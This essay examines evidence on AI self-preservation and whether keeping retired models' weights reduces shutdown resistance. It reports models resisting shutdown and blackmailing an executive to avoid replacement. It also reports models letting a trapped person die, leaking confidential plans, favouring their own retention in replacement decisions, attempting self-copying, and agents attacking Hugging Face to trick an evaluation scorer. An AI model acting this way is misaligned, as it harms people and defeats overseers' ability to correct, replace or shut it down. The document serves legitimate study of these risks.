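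However, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, repeated the test with clearer instructions. Thorstad reports that three leading models then stopped resisting altogether, even when the team told them that they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system.

If a model never resists being wiped, it can't resist being paused any less, so the experiment can't show whether backups matter to it. The message also gave the models a reason for the shutdown, which Palisade's phrase did not. An agent that cares about the work might mind being shut down less if a better system is taking over.

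### Confused instructions or a reason to finish

Rajamanoharan and Nanda think the original resistance came mostly from unclear instructions. Palisade's test told models both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and a model may not have been able to tell which mattered more. Their team gave shutdown explicit priority and told the models they could comply by requesting the next problem. When BlueDot Impact used this wording with o4-mini, resistance fell from 15 per cent to none in 100 runs. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but the drop is too large to be chance.

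DeepMind's team added a control in which the shutdown came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time. The team also found a source of confusion in the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out before acting. Because the maths was very easy and the warning was dramatic, this reasoning often raised the possibility that getting past the shutdown was the real puzzle.

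The control is good evidence against a strong final goal of survival, because a model that valued running for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist shutdown after the task. It is much weaker evidence against an instrumental reason to survive. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to stay on only while it has games left to play, and it would let its owner unplug it after its last game. A model that resists shutdown while it has problems to solve, and complies once it has solved them, behaves as the argument from goals predicts.

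The success of clearer instructions is also consistent with both explanations. A model could have a reason to stay on until it finishes its task and a stronger reason to do what the user asks, once the request is clear. Adding the instruction would then remove the resistance without removing the weaker reason. But o4-mini's original instruction was to allow the shutdown even with the task unfinished. It seems a stretch to call that ambiguous, since people would expect an employee to understand it the first time.

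Both sides can accept that the models were trying to complete a task they had just been given, but they disagree about how worrying that is. If a model's goals come from its instructions, whoever writes the instructions can add that shutdown takes priority, and this worked in nearly every model that Palisade and DeepMind tried it on. A pessimist will answer that developers can't write such an instruction for every harmful shortcut that helps with a task. The experiments don't settle this, because in each case researchers wrote the clearer instruction after seeing the problem.

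In a later update quoted in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as possible reasons why models resisted shutdown, but wrote that these "can't be the whole explanation". They think reinforcement learning most likely taught some models to put completing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. But according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, they haven't ruled out a learned preference against being shut down or replaced, which models might have acquired because survival is useful. The models often reported that they had acted to complete their tasks.

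Thorstad accepts that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too unless developers intervene. But he denies that Palisade's results are much evidence about whether people could stop an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe, because they come from one study of one harmless task, and clearer instructions solved most of the problem. He adds that the problem lay largely with one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. This fairly describes the runs that included an instruction to comply with shutdown. Without that instruction, however, o3 and GPT-5 resisted almost as consistently as Grok 4, and a user who asks an agent to work on a spreadsheet is unlikely to mention shutdown.

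If the models were trying to finish the task, a backup would reduce their motive to resist shutdown mainly by letting them finish it. To do that, it would have to include the context as well as the weights. If only the weights were saved, such a model would have almost as much reason to resist as if the shutdown were final.

### Blackmail under threat of replacement

Resisting shutdown harmed nobody in Palisade's test, but Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic built a situation in which a model could prevent its replacement only by doing something clearly wrong. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) describes how each of 16 models worked as an e-mail agent for a fictional company, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. The model could learn from the company's e-mails that an executive called Kyle planned to wipe it at 5 p.m. that day and replace it.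 Another e-mail contained evidence that Kyle was having an affair. In some versions, other employees had already tried and failed to change his mind about the replacement.

Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 per cent of runs when its replacement had different goals. Across five models from five companies, the rate ranged from 79 to 96 per cent. In a more extreme version of the test, the executive planning the replacement was trapped in a server room losing oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would save him. On average, the models let him die in about 60 per cent of runs. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 94 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 always accepted its replacement.

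In controls with no threat of replacement, the models almost never misbehaved. Salib quotes Lynch and colleagues as finding no blackmail and a single leak of confidential information, by Llama 4 Maverick. So having information about Kyle was not enough to make the models use it against him.

The models also did harm when they were not threatened. In a separate scenario, the company adopted a policy that conflicted with the model's assigned goal, and an apparent competitor asked the model for confidential plans. The researchers made clear that the model would not be replaced if it refused. All 16 models leaked the plans at least occasionally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 4 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 6 per cent, but several others did so 99 or 100 per cent of the time. The models leaked the plans to advance a goal, which suggests that some of the blackmail could also have been meant to advance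 one.

In one variant of their experiment, Lynch and colleagues removed the conflict between the model's goals and its replacement's. They gave the model no explicit goal, and it learned that its replacement would perform better and have exactly the same goals. An agent that cared only about its goals would have had nothing to lose from being replaced, and possibly something to gain. Salib reports that the models still misbehaved at high rates.

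The reasoning that Claude Opus 4 wrote out suggests that those results may reflect concern for its mandate rather than for its own existence. It noted Kyle's claim that the new system had the same priorities and objected that this "cannot be verified". Such distrust can give a purely goal-directed agent a reason to resist. Claude also reasoned that after the wipe it would lose all ability to advance its mandate, which treats the mandate as something it has to carry out itself, like the robot that wants to fetch the coffee itself. But in the same log Claude also called self-preservation critical, so the log could support more than one reading, and Salib cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

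Lynch and colleagues did not offer the models a backup, but this variant gives some idea of how they might have reacted to one. A successor with the same goals should reassure a goal-directed agent about as much as a copy of itself would. If Claude would not believe Kyle about the successor, it might not have believed an e-mail from him promising to archive its weights either. Developers may therefore gain little by promising a model a restoration it can't check.

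Writing for Human Progress, Boudry objects that the scenario all but scripted the result, and he describes the details of the prompt as red flashing arrows pointing towards blackmail. The scenario presented the shutdown as an irreversible erasure and included colleagues who mourned the AI in advance, one of whom said "we're losing our Alex in just a few hours". He thinks it would have been surprising if the output had not read like a desperate attempt to survive.

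The no-threat controls partly answer his objection, because a compromising secret did not produce blackmail without the threat. But a model that was continuing a story would also respond to the threat, since the story depends on it. His point about erasure is harder to answer because Lynch and colleagues did not compare the wipe with a milder ending, such as a retirement in which the company kept the model's files. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the blackmail depended on the shutdown being permanent.

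Models may also notice that they are in a test. Lynch and colleagues prompted some models to consider whether the situation was an evaluation, and the models blackmailed less in the runs where they suspected it was. Salib infers that models might behave worse in real deployment than in the laboratory. This may not hold generally, because suspicion doesn't always improve behaviour. In DeepMind's version of the maths test, some of the resistance to shutdown came from a model that thought the situation was a puzzle.

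These weaknesses are common in the field. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* rates 19 studies on whether they measure what they claim to, whether they cover all of it, and whether their results would hold outside the laboratory. No study did well on the last criterion. The review rates the support for self-preservation as weak, which is a judgment about the quality of the evidence, not an estimate of how likely the behaviour is. It covers systems from no later than mid-2025. The review also notes that a more realistic test of the most dangerous behaviour might be impossible to run responsibly, so the evidence could stay weak even if the risk were real.

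Chin reports that recent Claude models score at or close to zero on the original blackmail test after the training with principles and stories that Anthropic described in May 2026. This is encouraging because it shows that greater capability doesn't inevitably lead to high rates of blackmail. It is less clear what the training changed. Anthropic has also reported other problems in high-stakes tests of its agents, such as secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. Chin takes these as signs that the same underlying motive remains and now leads to other bad behavior. But helping someone commit fraud doesn't obviously keep a model running, and a model could do it out of excessive helpfulness.

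### Recommending one's own replacement

Training a model to say that it has no wish to survive may not change how it acts. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, therefore look for inconsistent decisions instead of asking models about their wishes. They show a model the test scores of two AI systems and ask whether a company should replace the old system with the new one. The new system is always better on average, by up to 5 percentage points. The model decides once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one, with the same scores both times.

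A company may have good reasons not to switch systems for a tiny improvement, so keeping the old one isn't a mistake in itself. Migliarini and colleagues define the self-preservation rate as how often a model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old one but switching when it plays the new one. A model that decided only on the evidence would score close to zero.

They tested 23 models on 1,000 such scenarios, and 13 of the models scored above 40 per cent. A fast version of Grok 4 scored highest, at 77.7 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored lowest, at 3.5 per cent. General ability didn't predict the result. GPT-5.1 scored 20.3 per cent, and the more capable GPT-5.2 scored 61.3 per cent. Models in the role of the old system often brought up switching costs or risks that weren't in the scenario, then dismissed the same concerns when they were in the role of the new system.

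Longer reasoning usually lowered models' self-preservation scores. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b scored 69.8 per cent when set to reason briefly and 37.9 per cent when set to reason at length. This counts against the idea that self-preservation emerges because a model has thought harder about its goals. However, Migliarini and colleagues found that longer reasoning sometimes led a model to recognise that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from the model giving the answer the testers wanted.

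Another weakness of the measure is that a model given a role may simply argue for its side, as a lawyer would. Migliarini and colleagues address this by also asking each model to decide as a neutral outsider. For the models with the highest rates, the neutral decisions usually matched those made in the role of the new system but often differed from those made in the role of the old one. This suggests that reluctance to be replaced causes more of the inconsistency than eagerness to be installed. It doesn't show that the reluctance comes from a goal, since a model could have learned from human writing that people tend to defend their jobs.

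One part of the study comes closer to the question of backups than any other published test. Migliarini and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt for two versions of the open model Qwen3-30B, one of which reasons at length before it answers. The table gives the self-preservation rate as a percentage.

| What the added sentence told the model | Standard version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
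| Nothing added | 76.6 | 33.2 |
| A competitor will also answer, for comparison | 81.4 | 38.9 |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9 | 16.7 |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7 | 19.7 |
| Put the company's interests above its own | 48.3 | 27.4 |
| It should accept replacement | 32.1 | 3.2 |

Describing the successor as a fine-tuned version of the old model lowered the inconsistency rate by 8.7 points in the standard version and 16.5 points in the reasoning version. A fine-tuned successor isn't a backup, since further training may have changed its goals. But if a model becomes more willing to step aside for something that partly continues it, it might respond at least as well to the promise of an exact copy. This guess is reasonable but weakly supported. The reasoning version's rate without any added sentence had a standard deviation of almost 15 points between runs, so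 chance could account for much of its drop. In the standard version, most of the inconsistency remained after the reassurance.

Models also favoured others from their own product family in a version with real names and published test scores. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was in use, it endorsed its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89 per cent of trials but accepted Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent, even though Claude had the stronger scores. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether this preference comes from text about product families in the training data or from deliberate training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite fault and agreed to be replaced by nearly any challenger, including some with lower scores. A company wouldn't want to rely on that advice either, so a low self-preservation rate may reflect excessive deference instead of good judgement.

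In a further variant, the old system had a known tendency to produce malicious or vulnerable code. With this flaw added, the rate fell in three of the six models tested and rose in the other three. All of these results concern recommendations about imaginary upgrades. None of the models lost anything by recommending the new system, and none could prevent the switch.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested models that could act on their decisions. It reports that all eight of the newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, sometimes misbehaved to protect themselves or another model. Nobody had assigned them this goal, so an unfinished task seems to explain their behavior less fully than it explains Palisade's results.

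### The missing test of restorability

No published experiment appears to have varied whether a model's weights would be kept or whether anyone would restore the model. Most tests describe one kind of ending or mix several. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, for example, uses 36 scenarios that cover shutdown, replacement, migration, lockout and deactivation, but reports a single average score for all of them. If a model objected strongly to deactivation but not at all to being moved to another server, the average would not show the difference.

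Few experiments have given a model the chance to treat copying itself as a way to avoid shutdown. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, came close in December 2024 when it evaluated OpenAI's o1. The researchers gave the model a strongly worded goal and let it find messages saying that it would soon be replaced. According to Chin, o1 tried to copy itself in about 2 per cent of tests. Apollo was testing what the model could do, and did not run a comparison in which someone else had already made a copy.

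A direct test could keep Palisade's maths problems and change only the warning about what will happen next. Four versions of the warning would cover most of the argument, and the pattern of resistance across them should differ depending on why a model resists. The predictions in the table assume the model believes the warning and that nobody else will finish the problems.

| What the warning says | A model that wants the task finished | A model that values the survival of its weights | A model with a habit of getting past obstacles |
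|---|---|---|---|
| The machine will pause for ten minutes and the model will continue from its saved state | Hardly resists | Hardly resists | Resists |
| The developer will archive the weights, discard the context and set no date for running them again | Resists | Resists a little, if at all | Resists |
| The developer will retrain the model and put it to other work | Resists | Resists unless the developer keeps the old weights | Resists |
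| The developer will delete every copy | Resists | Resists most | Resists |

If the argument from backups applies to current models, resistance should be lowest before the pause. If resistance is equally high in all four conditions, backups don't reduce it in that model, and the developer should look for the cause in its training or in the instructions. A cause in the training data may be hard to spot. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. Resistance to shutdown was one of the eight behaviours they targeted. Machine-learning researchers did little better than chance at predicting what such data would do to a model.

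A model that protects its present goals would be hard to identify from these four conditions alone, because it might resist retraining and deletion about equally. Researchers could identify it by varying the purpose of the retraining, since it should resist retraining that reverses its goals more than retraining that improves its grammar.

In a second set of runs, researchers could tell the model that another system would finish the problems and submit the answers. A model whose only goal was to get the task finished should then accept all four endings. If it still resisted deletion but not the pause, that would be fairly strong evidence that it had a goal besides finishing the task.

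Researchers would need to control the tone of the warnings, because "You will never run again" sounds more like a line from a film than "the process will resume at 14:10" does. They could write each warning in both flat administrative language and dramatic language. If a model resisted a dramatically worded pause more than a flatly worded deletion, imitation of fiction would explain its behavior better than a calculation about survival.

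The wording of the instructions also matters, because wording that reduces resistance to zero, like DeepMind's, or produces it in nearly every run would make all the conditions look the same. Researchers would do better to start from something in between, such as the request that left Grok 4 resisting about 70 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 70 to 60 per cent at the usual significance level, they would need about 350 runs in each condition. With 100 runs each, they could reliably detect only a drop of about 20 points.

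The hardest part would be making the model believe the warning. Claude Opus 4 doubted what Kyle wrote about its successor, and an AI has good reason to doubt promises that people make in what may be a test. For the pause, at least, researchers could actually stop and restore the agent several times before the decisive warning, so that its context recorded restarts that had happened as announced. They could then ask copies of the model, in separate runs, how likely they thought restoration was, and check whether resistance fell as that estimate rose.

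The answer might still depend on what the model identifies with. *The Artificial Self* argues that an AI can coherently identify with its present instance, its weights or its character, among other things. According to *Literature Review*, a summary of that paper, changing what a model identifies with can alter its tendency to do harm as much as changing its explicit goals. Researchers could therefore repeat the four conditions with models trained to identify with different things, as Hao and Ho did for hypothetical choices. A model that identified with its weights should have little reason to resist being archived. One that identified with its present conversation would lose as much in the archive condition as in the deletion condition, since the developer discards the context in both.

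## Deployed systems and the preservation of retired models

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, about a year after releasing it. This is the model that tried to blackmail an executive in Lynch and colleagues' simulation. Requests to a retired model fail, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. The company gave developers two months' notice and recommended Claude Opus 4.8 as a replacement.

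Retiring a deployed model is a poor test of whether it had a motive to keep running. The company stops running the weights, and a chatbot that answers tax questions cannot interfere with that decision and may have no information about it. What happens to the weights afterwards matters more for the argument that backups remove the motive.

### What Anthropic keeps, and why

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has released publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. When it retires a model, Anthropic will also interview the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and store the transcripts with the weights.

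Anthropic gives four reasons for preserving retired models and lists shutdown avoidance first. In its tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and it argued hardest when its successor would not share its values. Two other reasons are that some users are attached to a particular model and that researchers want to study old ones. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that retirement might matter morally for the models' own sake.

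Anthropic thinks training can fix only part of the problem, so it also wants to change the real circumstances that models seem to object to. Its commitment to preserve retired models applies the argument from backups. The commitment can work only if models believe it, and Opus 4 doubted what the executive in the simulation wrote about its successor. Nobody appears to have tested whether telling a model about the commitment makes it resist less. The later fall in Claude's blackmail rate doesn't show whether it does, because Anthropic had changed the models' training in the meantime.

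Storing a model's weights is much cheaper than offering the model to the public. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Serving the same model to the public requires expensive chips that the company could be using for the model's successor. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available grows roughly in proportion to their number, and describes storing the weights as a small, low-cost first step.

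Other developers may well keep their old weights too, but that is different from publicly promising to. In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, called the commitments "steps beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*. He follows the industry closely, but this was his impression rather than the result of a survey. Models with openly published weights could survive without a promise, even if their developer deleted its own copy, because thousands of people may have downloaded them.

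### Which shutdowns the promise covers

Anthropic's promise directly addresses only one of the events that people call shutdown, which is the deletion of every copy.

| Event | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Pause, or the end of a conversation | Nothing about saving the context of an individual conversation |
| Hardware loss | To preserve the weights, without any detail about how many copies it keeps or where |
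| Retirement | To keep the weights and record the model's preferences, but not to act on them |
| Deletion of every copy | Not to do this to a covered model while the company exists |
| Replacement | Nothing that would prevent or delay it |
| Retraining | To keep the released version, but not every version that training produces along the way |

The promise also doesn't cover experimental models that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much, and Anthropic makes no commitment about what would happen to the files if the company closed. The text contains no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic can reduce that risk by declining to run the copies it holds, but someone could still steal them.

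Anthropic says that keeping the weights of retired models preserves its ability to run them again, but it does not promise to do so. In *Model deprecations*, it "hopes" to make past models publicly available at some point. The commitment to keep the weights would therefore reassure a model that objects to permanent deletion, but not one that wants to finish a project.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, a LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's article, one commenter suggested that Anthropic commit to restarting old models from time to time, because this would satisfy their self-preservation better than storage. Another expected this to involve most of the cost of running them continuously, with few of the benefits. The first replied that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so running a model once a month would take very little computing power, unless the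 software it needs was hard to reinstall.

So far one retired model has received more than storage. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users can still talk to the model and developers can apply for access. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter, to run for at least three months. Staff review and post its essays but don't edit them. Anthropic says it is not committing to do the same for other models.

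Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 running partly because users and researchers were fond of it. If popularity decides which models keep running, a model that wanted to keep running would have a reason to make itself popular. There is no sign that Opus 3 did this deliberately, and there is nothing wrong with being pleasant to users. But a developer that wants its models to be honest with people might prefer a different criterion.

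Opus 3 remains available, but it ordinarily has no memory of earlier conversations. For the newsletter, Anthropic plans to experiment with including past essays in the model's context. This would give the model a record of those essays when it writes a new one, a small backup of memory in addition to the backup of its weights.

### Models' statements about retirement and memory

Anthropic tried out its retirement interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked the company to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Opus 3 wrote that it was "at peace" with retiring, but hoped that its "spark" would endure in some form and that future systems would benefit from what people had learned from it. Neither model asked Anthropic to cancel its retirement, as far as the company's accounts show.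 Opus 3's hope is closer to wanting its goals to continue than to wanting to keep running.

Models still in service have expressed more concern about memory. Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 three times for its system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. According to the website AI Productivity, the model called its lack of continuity a significant concern and asked for some form of persistent memory. *Model Welfare*, an unofficial summary of the later Claude Mythos Preview's system card, reports that this model also wanted memory, which users would control. The model found deprecation acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. When several Claude models rated their feelings about 18 aspects of their situation, deprecation and having no say over their successors scored lowest.

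For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic also measured how much such preferences mattered to the model. It collected changes that the model had suggested to its own treatment, then asked the model to choose between one of these changes and doing something useful or avoiding harm. Mythos Preview chose the change over saving a user several hours of work 83 per cent of the time, but chose it over avoiding a minor harm, such as writing someone an insulting message, only 12 per cent of the time. If these answers reflect how the model would act, its wishes about its own treatment are much weaker than its reluctance to hurt people.

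Across five Claude models, avoiding the end of the current conversation was chosen over minor helpfulness only 27 per cent of the time, one of the lowest rates for any change, compared with 88 per cent for forming lasting relationships. Mythos Preview differed most from the earlier models on the deprecation of its weights, where its figure was 55 percentage points higher. Taken at face value, this is what one would expect from a model that identifies with its weights more than with any one instance, and archiving those weights should reassure such a model.

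Interviews by Eleos AI Research, which independently assessed the model for the same card, complicate this. Mythos Preview described its identity as a pattern of values, particularly curiosity, honesty and care, and was calm about being ephemeral. A model that sees itself this way might have less to fear from losing its weights than from retraining that changed its values.

### Why these statements are weak evidence

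Developers train models on how to talk about themselves, so a model's calm acceptance of retirement may simply be what it has learned to write. Anthropic uses a document called Claude's constitution, which describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, at several stages of training. When the company traced Mythos Preview's frequent expressions of uncertainty to the training data, it often found material about this subject. After 259 interviews with two versions of the model, Eleos concluded that what it said about itself closely reflected the constitution. Mowshowitz saw a similar problem in the next model, writing in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that it answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them.

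Anthropic replies, in effect, that it did not directly train Mythos Preview to have preferences about its treatment, so these emerged on their own. But training can shape an answer indirectly. The model's view that deprecation is acceptable if the weights survive matches a policy Anthropic published before releasing the model. If the announcement or discussions of it were in the training data, the model could be repeating the company's view. It could also have reached that view because an archive really would serve its goals, and its answer would look the same either way.

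The framing of a question also makes a large difference. With a neutral question, Mythos Preview preferred changes to its treatment over minor helpfulness 59 per cent of the time. When the prompt said the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, the figure was 83 or 91 per cent (the card gives both). Within a given framing, the model was consistent: Anthropic asked each question 30 times with small changes in wording and order, and only 8 per cent of the answers disagreed with the model's usual one. A model's answers can therefore be consistent and still depend heavily on who seems to be asking.

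The retirement interviews have a similar weakness. The interviewers told Opus 3 how users had responded to it before it wrote about being at peace. It said it would like to share its ideas outside conversations with users, but Anthropic suggested the newsletter, and the model agreed. Anthropic acknowledges that the context, a model's trust in the company, and its confidence that the interview is genuine may all bias these answers.

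Mythos Preview warned in 83 per cent of its interviews that training might have made its reports unreliable, according to *Section 5*, a companion page to the unofficial summary. The warning is sensible, but training probably produced it too, so it doesn't make the reports more reliable. Eleos also found that the model's stated preferences among harmless tasks only weakly predicted its choices, which is a reason to prefer evidence from behaviour.

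None of this shows that the statements are false. A model might sound calm about retirement because it has no motive to avoid it, or because it has one and is hiding it so that Anthropic won't train it away. Complaints are no easier to interpret, since the model may be imitating human writing.

### Motive in the incidents of 2026

Behaviour outside planned shutdown tests should be better evidence, and in 2026 several companies disclosed that their agents had acted without authorization. In the most closely studied case, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July, during an evaluation of their computer security skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' messages and written reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It concluded that their main goal seemed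 to be to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

METR used AI to identify the reasons written down by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest period. Of these agents, 97 mentioned the scorer and 21 mentioned wanting to help other agents. Self-preservation is not among the seven kinds of reason METR lists, though its staff did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

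Some agents even volunteered for experiments that would help the others but were likely to end or ruin their own attempt at the task. One with plenty of computing budget left hesitated because stopping would forfeit its chance of success, then agreed because it thought that chance was already close to zero. Another, with a smaller budget, passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and more time. These agents treated continued operation as a means to an end, and they were willing to stop when a successor or the group could make better use of the work.

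This counts against the idea that these agents valued the survival of their own instance above everything else. It tells us less about how they would react to the deletion of their model, because many of them were instances of the same model, and its weights were never at risk.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was surprised by how willing the agents were to make sacrifices for one another. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) argues that another jump of this size could lead agents to keep a covert copy of themselves running inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of this within six months. A commenter on the article doubted that "rogue agency" was the best description, and thought the agents might just be trying very hard to complete their task. That reading is compatible with covert copying, because an agent that only wanted to complete its task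 could still have an instrumental reason to copy itself, though the July incident is not an example of this.

### Bengio's statement and what observation can show

Bengio told The Guardian that frontier models already show signs of self-preservation, referring to experiments rather than incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Landymore, *AI Godfather Warns That It's Starting to Show Signs of Self-Preservation*, reports that he was arguing against granting AI systems rights, which he fears would prevent people from shutting them down. In an interview for the World Economic Forum, he gave a more general reason for expecting trouble, saying that almost every entity wants to preserve itself and that people will want to shut AIs down to replace them with better versions.

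Landymore, by contrast, thinks the models in the same experiments were probably reproducing patterns from their training data, and he points out that they are notoriously bad at following instructions. He also warns against comparing their "survival drives" with biological ones.

"Signs" is a fair word for what the experiments found, since some models acted in ways that would have kept them running. Bengio's general principle is much broader than those findings support. The agents trained to be neutral about run length are an exception to it, and the agents that gave up their runs in July are at least hard to reconcile with it. Landymore's explanation is also incomplete, because poor instruction-following can't explain why models resisted shutdown when they had no instruction about it, or why the threat of replacement made blackmail so much more common.

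Bengio and Anthropic take the same experiments seriously but draw different practical conclusions. Bengio wants to ensure that people can always switch AI systems off, while Anthropic has made a concession to the systems it switches off. These positions are compatible as long as the concession is only to keep the retired model's file, but a developer's promise never to stop running a model would conflict with Bengio's aim.

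The disagreement about motive is hard to settle by watching deployed systems, because a motive depends partly on what a system would have done in other circumstances. Suppose an agent copies its files to a second server the night before its operator shuts it down. It may have wanted to survive, to protect its work, or to follow a general instruction to keep backups. All three motives would leave the same log entry. To tell them apart, the operator would have to rerun the agent in the same situation without the planned shutdown, or with its work already saved elsewhere.

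Investigators can rarely run the model involved after a real incident. METR had no access to the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told it that the company's own researchers had none either. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to be able to search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, retrain models without parts of that data to see what changes.

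A single agent that knowingly ends its own run shows that not every capable agent prioritizes keeping its own instance running. One unprompted escape would show that agents can escape without a researcher scripting it. A long record of shutdowns without resistance shows much less about whether models would resist, because most deployed models have never had both advance warning of a shutdown and the means to prevent it.

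Bengio warned the World Economic Forum that if AIs used their growing skill in cybersecurity to copy themselves onto many computers, people could no longer simply switch them off. This would be true whatever the AIs' motive, even if they made the copies only to finish a task.
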